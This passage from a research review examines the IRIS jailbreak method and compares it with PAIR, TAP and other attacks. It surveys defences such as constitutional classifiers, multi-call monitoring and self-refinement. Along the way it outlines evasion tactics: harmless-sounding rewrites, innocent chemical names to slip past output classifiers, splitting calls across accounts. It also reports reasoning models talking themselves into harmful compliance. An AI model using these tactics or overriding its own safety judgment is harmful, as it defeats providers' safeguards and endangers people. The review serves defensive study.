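Each target was about 16 points more vulnerable to its own rewrites than to the other model's, which is too large a difference to be chance with 390 questions. Rewriting skill alone doesn't explain this, because a better rewriter's prompts should have worked better on both targets. This is fairly good evidence that a self-jailbreak effect exists in these two models, but both were weaker than GPT-4, and the judge was again GPT-3.5.

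The most clearly new part of IRIS is therefore its second stage, Rate+Enhance. Takemoto's method stops when the judge accepts an answer, without prompting the target to make it more harmful. Rate+Enhance also accounted for most of IRIS's success on the April version of GPT-4 Turbo.

### What happens with equal budgets?

More recent work gives a fairer picture of PAIR and TAP. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, re-ran 11 attacks with the same limit on calls to the target. IRIS was not one of them. Their main measure is ASR@B, the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within B target calls. For $n$ requests,

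$$\mathrm{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le b\le B} G(x_i, y_{i,b}),$$

where $y_{i,b}$ is the target's answer on call $b$ for request $x_i$, and $G$ is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum means that one success is enough.

The choice of the budget B can change which attack looks best, so a success rate reported without it can mislead. Best-of-N, one of the simplest attacks in the study, uses no attacker model and keeps resending the request with random changes to its characters. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 calls (96.0% vs. 91.5%).

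With 100 calls per request, PAIR and TAP still worked well on GPT-4o but much less well on gpt-oss, OpenAI's newer open-weight models:

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 85.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.0% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.5% | 22.5% |

These results may understate PAIR's performance. He and colleagues let it run for up to 100 iterations, each building on the last, instead of the short parallel chains its designers recommend. The choice of attacker model also affects how TAP and PAIR compare. On JailbreakBench, replacing one 7-billion-parameter attacker with another cut TAP's average lead over PAIR across five targets from 17 points to 6, although the lead barely changed on a second benchmark.

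The study can also be roughly compared with the IRIS paper, since both report results for GPT-4o on JailbreakBench. IRIS succeeded on 95% of requests with an average of 4.7 queries. In the new study, TAP succeeded on 87% with 24.3 target calls, and PAIR on 69% with 41.3. The judges differed, the GPT-4o versions may have differed too, and PAIR and TAP again had a weak attacker. Still, IRIS did better than both, and its advantage in calls is about as large as in the original table.

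However, IRIS is not clearly the best jailbreak method. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites the request and embeds it in another task, succeeded on 98% of the same requests with an average of only 2.5 calls to the target model. ReNeLLM often needs many more calls to its attacker model, so IRIS may use fewer calls in total. But Ramesh and colleagues did not compare the two, and their claim to have set "a new standard" for interpretable jailbreaks looks too strong.

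On newer commercial models, the same researchers allowed only 20 calls to the target and used a stricter judge. TAP succeeded on 50% of requests with GPT-5, 43% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own attack, ReCode, uses a small open model to rewrite the requests and succeeded on 85%, 46% and 80%. Without the rewriting, it succeeded on 5%, 4% and 12%, though it had only five tries. Rewriting therefore still seems to matter on these models, but a model other than the target can do it.

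A fair comparison would give IRIS, PAIR and TAP the same attacker model, target version, reply length and judge. It should also apply Rate+Enhance, IRIS's second stage, to the final answers from PAIR and TAP. If that closed most of the gap, IRIS's lead would come mostly from this stage, which anyone could add to the older attacks.

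## What does IRIS imply for defences?

Ramesh and colleagues left testing defences against IRIS to future work, so its lessons for defenders are inferred from the attack results. The two most important are that safety training should cover requests to rate or illustrate harmful text, and that providers should check what a model writes as well as what users ask. Later work supports the second lesson well. But as far as the published attack lists show, nobody has run IRIS against any of the newer defences, and the closest substitutes are PAIR and TAP.

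### Blocking the prompts or fixing the weakness

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that IRIS's fixed prompt format may be easy to detect. Blocking just the Rate+Enhance query would remove the stage that contributed most to the attack's success on the April GPT-4 Turbo. But they also suggest generating the templates automatically, and a filter for the old wording would then miss the new versions. The rewritten requests already differ every time.

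*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards against attacks other than IRIS on three older models. PromptGuard, a small filter for incoming prompts, caught every prompt from two attacks with fixed templates, but only 33% to 38% of those from PAIR and TAP. The paper's own system, which compares prompts with a growing library of known attacks and attack strategies, also caught all of the fixed-template prompts, and it caught 70% to 91% of the PAIR and TAP attacks.

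Even a single attack method has many variants. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best-scoring setup of PAIR failed on some requests where other setups succeeded. A company that patches only the published setup therefore leaves its model vulnerable to the other setups on those requests.

A model can also learn to refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of its content. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with eleven single-prompt attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Those three may have been refusing prompts because of their form, though judging errors or genuine robustness could also explain the result. If they were reacting to form,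 they would probably also refuse harmless requests in the same form, such as role-play.

### Requests to rate and illustrate harm

A model that refuses a direct request may still write the same content when asked for an example of text that deserves the highest harm rating. Claude 3 Opus never did this without a refined prompt, so models can resist such requests. The obvious remedy is to include them in safety training.

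A model that refused whenever the subject was dangerous would mainly hurt people who work with harmful content for legitimate reasons. It would be useless to content moderators, who need models to rate harmful posts, and to red teams, who need harmful examples to test their filters.

However, the enhancing step of Rate+Enhance is riskier than the rating step, because it produces a more harmful text, while rating adds almost nothing to the harm a text can do. Training a model to rate texts and refuse to make them more harmful would preserve most moderation work, but not red-teaming.

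Large companies can get round this by using internal models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, got harmful examples for Anthropic's filters from a model that had not been trained to refuse. Outside researchers would need special access. OpenAI has taken this approach with hacking. It blocked exploit creation at launch but plans to open complex security workflows to trusted users, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

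### Checking what the model writes

A check on the model's output works however the user framed the request. It should work particularly well against IRIS, because the attack's final output is harmful content in ordinary prose, not hidden by code or a cipher.

The best evidence for such checks comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. On a sample of prompts from human attackers, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

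They also offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is much stronger evidence than a test on a fixed set of prompts, because the participants could adapt to the defence. One of their two most successful tactics was rewording questions to sound harmless, which is close to what the first stage of IRIS does.

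That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, so it was unusable as a product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It stopped over 95% of automated attacks, but no human red team had tested it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then reported ways around the earlier design. For instance, attackers could have the model use innocent names for chemicals, so that a classifier that read only the reply would not flag it. Their new classifiers read the reply together with the conversation. To save money, they screen all traffic with a probe of the model's internal activations and pass about 5.5% of it to a second classifier.

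In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found only one attack that got this system to answer more than five of eight target questions. No attack got it to answer all eight in half the detail an unguarded model would give. The system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

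These results are hard to apply to IRIS. The classifiers covered only weapons of mass destruction, while the AdvBench Subset includes phishing, identity theft and piracy. A provider could write rules for those subjects too, but false alarms would probably rise because the subjects overlap more with ordinary questions. The bounties rewarded jailbreaks that worked on many questions, while the IRIS evaluation counts each harmful reply as a success, so a system could do very well in the bounties and still let some IRIS attacks through.

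Adding more layers of defence blocks more attacks but also reduces usefulness. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that its most secure combination of defences cut attack success by 98.2% and usefulness by 14.3%. A milder combination cut attack success by 94.6% and usefulness by 7.8%.

### Looking at several calls together

Many people ask a model why it refused. It is much more suspicious when one account goes through the whole IRIS sequence of refusal, explanation, rewrite and new attempt within a few minutes. A provider that looks at each call separately will miss this pattern.

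A single refusal is also weak evidence that an attack has failed, since repeating the request sometimes works, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. OpenAI reports that it has improved how its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra handle context across conversations, and that it treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively.

In *Break Me If You Can*, Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor of whole dialogues caught 76% of attacks by a later self-jailbreak method, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, but did less well once the attack was adapted to it. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, this monitor would raise about 650 false alarms for each attack it caught. That is far too many to justify blocking users whenever it raises an alarm, but it could be reasonable as a first screen, since the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system escalates a similar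 share of traffic.

Monitoring across calls also requires storing conversations. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Anthropic's Fable model must accept 30 days of data retention. Legitimate red-teamers would produce the same patterns as attackers, so they would need a way to identify themselves. Attackers can also spread their calls over several accounts or have a different model do the rewriting, as Ramesh and colleagues did for Claude 3. In the second case, the target model receives only the finished prompt and the Rate+Enhance query.

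*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a more unusual defence, which tries to end the attack early with decoy replies that fool the attacker's judge into recording a success. Across four attacks and six target models, fooling the judge accounted for an average of 69% of the successful defences. The 20-word rule in IRIS would be very easy to fool, but that might not help, because IRIS would then pass the decoy to Rate+Enhance, which usually worked on the April GPT-4 Turbo even when it started from a harmless text.

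### The same skill used for protection

Models can also revise their own answers to remove harm. Kim and Cho (2025), in *Break the Breakout*, tested this on Starling and Zephyr, two small open models with little safety training. A separate "cost model" scores each reply for harm. If the score is too high, the language model describes what is wrong with the reply, then writes a safer one. This can repeat until the score is low enough.

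They used 619 jailbreak prompts and generated 2,623 replies per model. These are the attack success rates after one round:

| Defence | Starling | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 79.7% |
| SmoothLLM, the best of the older defences tested | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| Self-refinement | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Self-refinement with the exchange formatted as data | 0.5% | 1.8% |

These numbers probably overstate how well the method works, because the same cost model decides which replies to refine and which attacks count as successes. If it misses a harmful reply, the reply is sent unrefined and the attack counts as a failure. The prompts were also not adapted to the defence. Self-refinement slightly reduced the measured helpfulness of safe replies on Starling but raised it on Zephyr. Each round of refinement takes two more calls to the model.

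*SoK* found that a simpler form of self-checking worked less well. With a self-evaluation defence on Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests and TAP on 38%. Reminding the model to be safe cut both attacks' success rates to 6%, but the model refused 22% of harmless test prompts, compared with 5.2% under self-evaluation.

Self-critique can serve attack or defence because a critique identifies what makes a text harmful, and that information is equally useful for removing the harm or adding to it. The outcome depends on the instruction that follows, which comes from the attacker in IRIS and from the provider in Kim and Cho's defence.

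The self-refinement failures that Kim and Cho report fit this explanation. The critique was often correct, but the model then followed the jailbreak instructions still in the original prompt. Formatting the exchange as data, an idea they borrowed from a type of jailbreak, reduced this problem, apparently because the model no longer treated the prompt as instructions. So a provider that uses self-critique should keep the user's text from steering the revision. It should also avoid training models to refuse all discussion of harmful text, since self-critique depends on their ability to discuss it.

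Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can also recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) documents models that identify a risk and later override their own assessment. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), this happens without the user trying to deceive the model. One model recognised that a request to steal credit card details was a problem, then reasoned that the request must be for security purposes. Both papers call this self-jailbreaking, but it differs from IRIS, in which an attacker directs every step.

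### Training models to reason about safety

Several defences try to make this reasoning more reliable. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. SafeChain trains the model on examples of reasoning about safety. SafeRemind, the paper's own method, inserts a safety reminder into the model's reasoning when the model seems about to commit to a course of action.

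When PAIR was used to attack the model, an automated judge rated 68% of replies safe with no defence, 73% with SafeChain and 91% with SafeRemind. But PAIR was a weak test here, because only 53% of the undefended model's replies were rated safe with no attack. SafeRemind also raised refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from 4.4% to 19.2%, while SafeChain left that rate about the same.

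*IntentionReasoner* (2025) puts the reasoning in a separate guard model, which infers the user's intent and can rewrite a risky request into a safer one. This is roughly the reverse of IRIS's first stage. On one small model, the largest version of the guard cut the average success rate of five attacks from 74.4% to 0.4%.

Attacks designed for a particular defence do far better. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on gpt-oss, even though PAIR and TAP had done much worse on those models than on GPT-4o. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an adaptive attack succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, a defence designed to stop jailbreaks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks also defeated Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier. So if a defence stopped the published version of IRIS, we would still know little about whether it could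 stop a version adjusted to get past it.

### What recent system cards show

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2026) found that almost all the leading 2025 models it tested were still vulnerable to self-prompting attacks.

Developers report clear progress since then. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also re-tests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and attacks it with its latest automated red-teaming models. But a persistent attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. OpenAI also has classifiers as a further layer of defence.

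Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It acknowledges that its classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline uses, though with fewer false alarms than when Fable 5 launched. thezvi says the range of biology questions that Fable diverts to an older model is sometimes comically broad.

Whether a defence succeeds depends on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Many of the requests used to test IRIS, such as writing a phishing email, would probably not count as critical on any company's severity scale. A model could therefore have no known critical jailbreak and still be vulnerable to IRIS on such requests.
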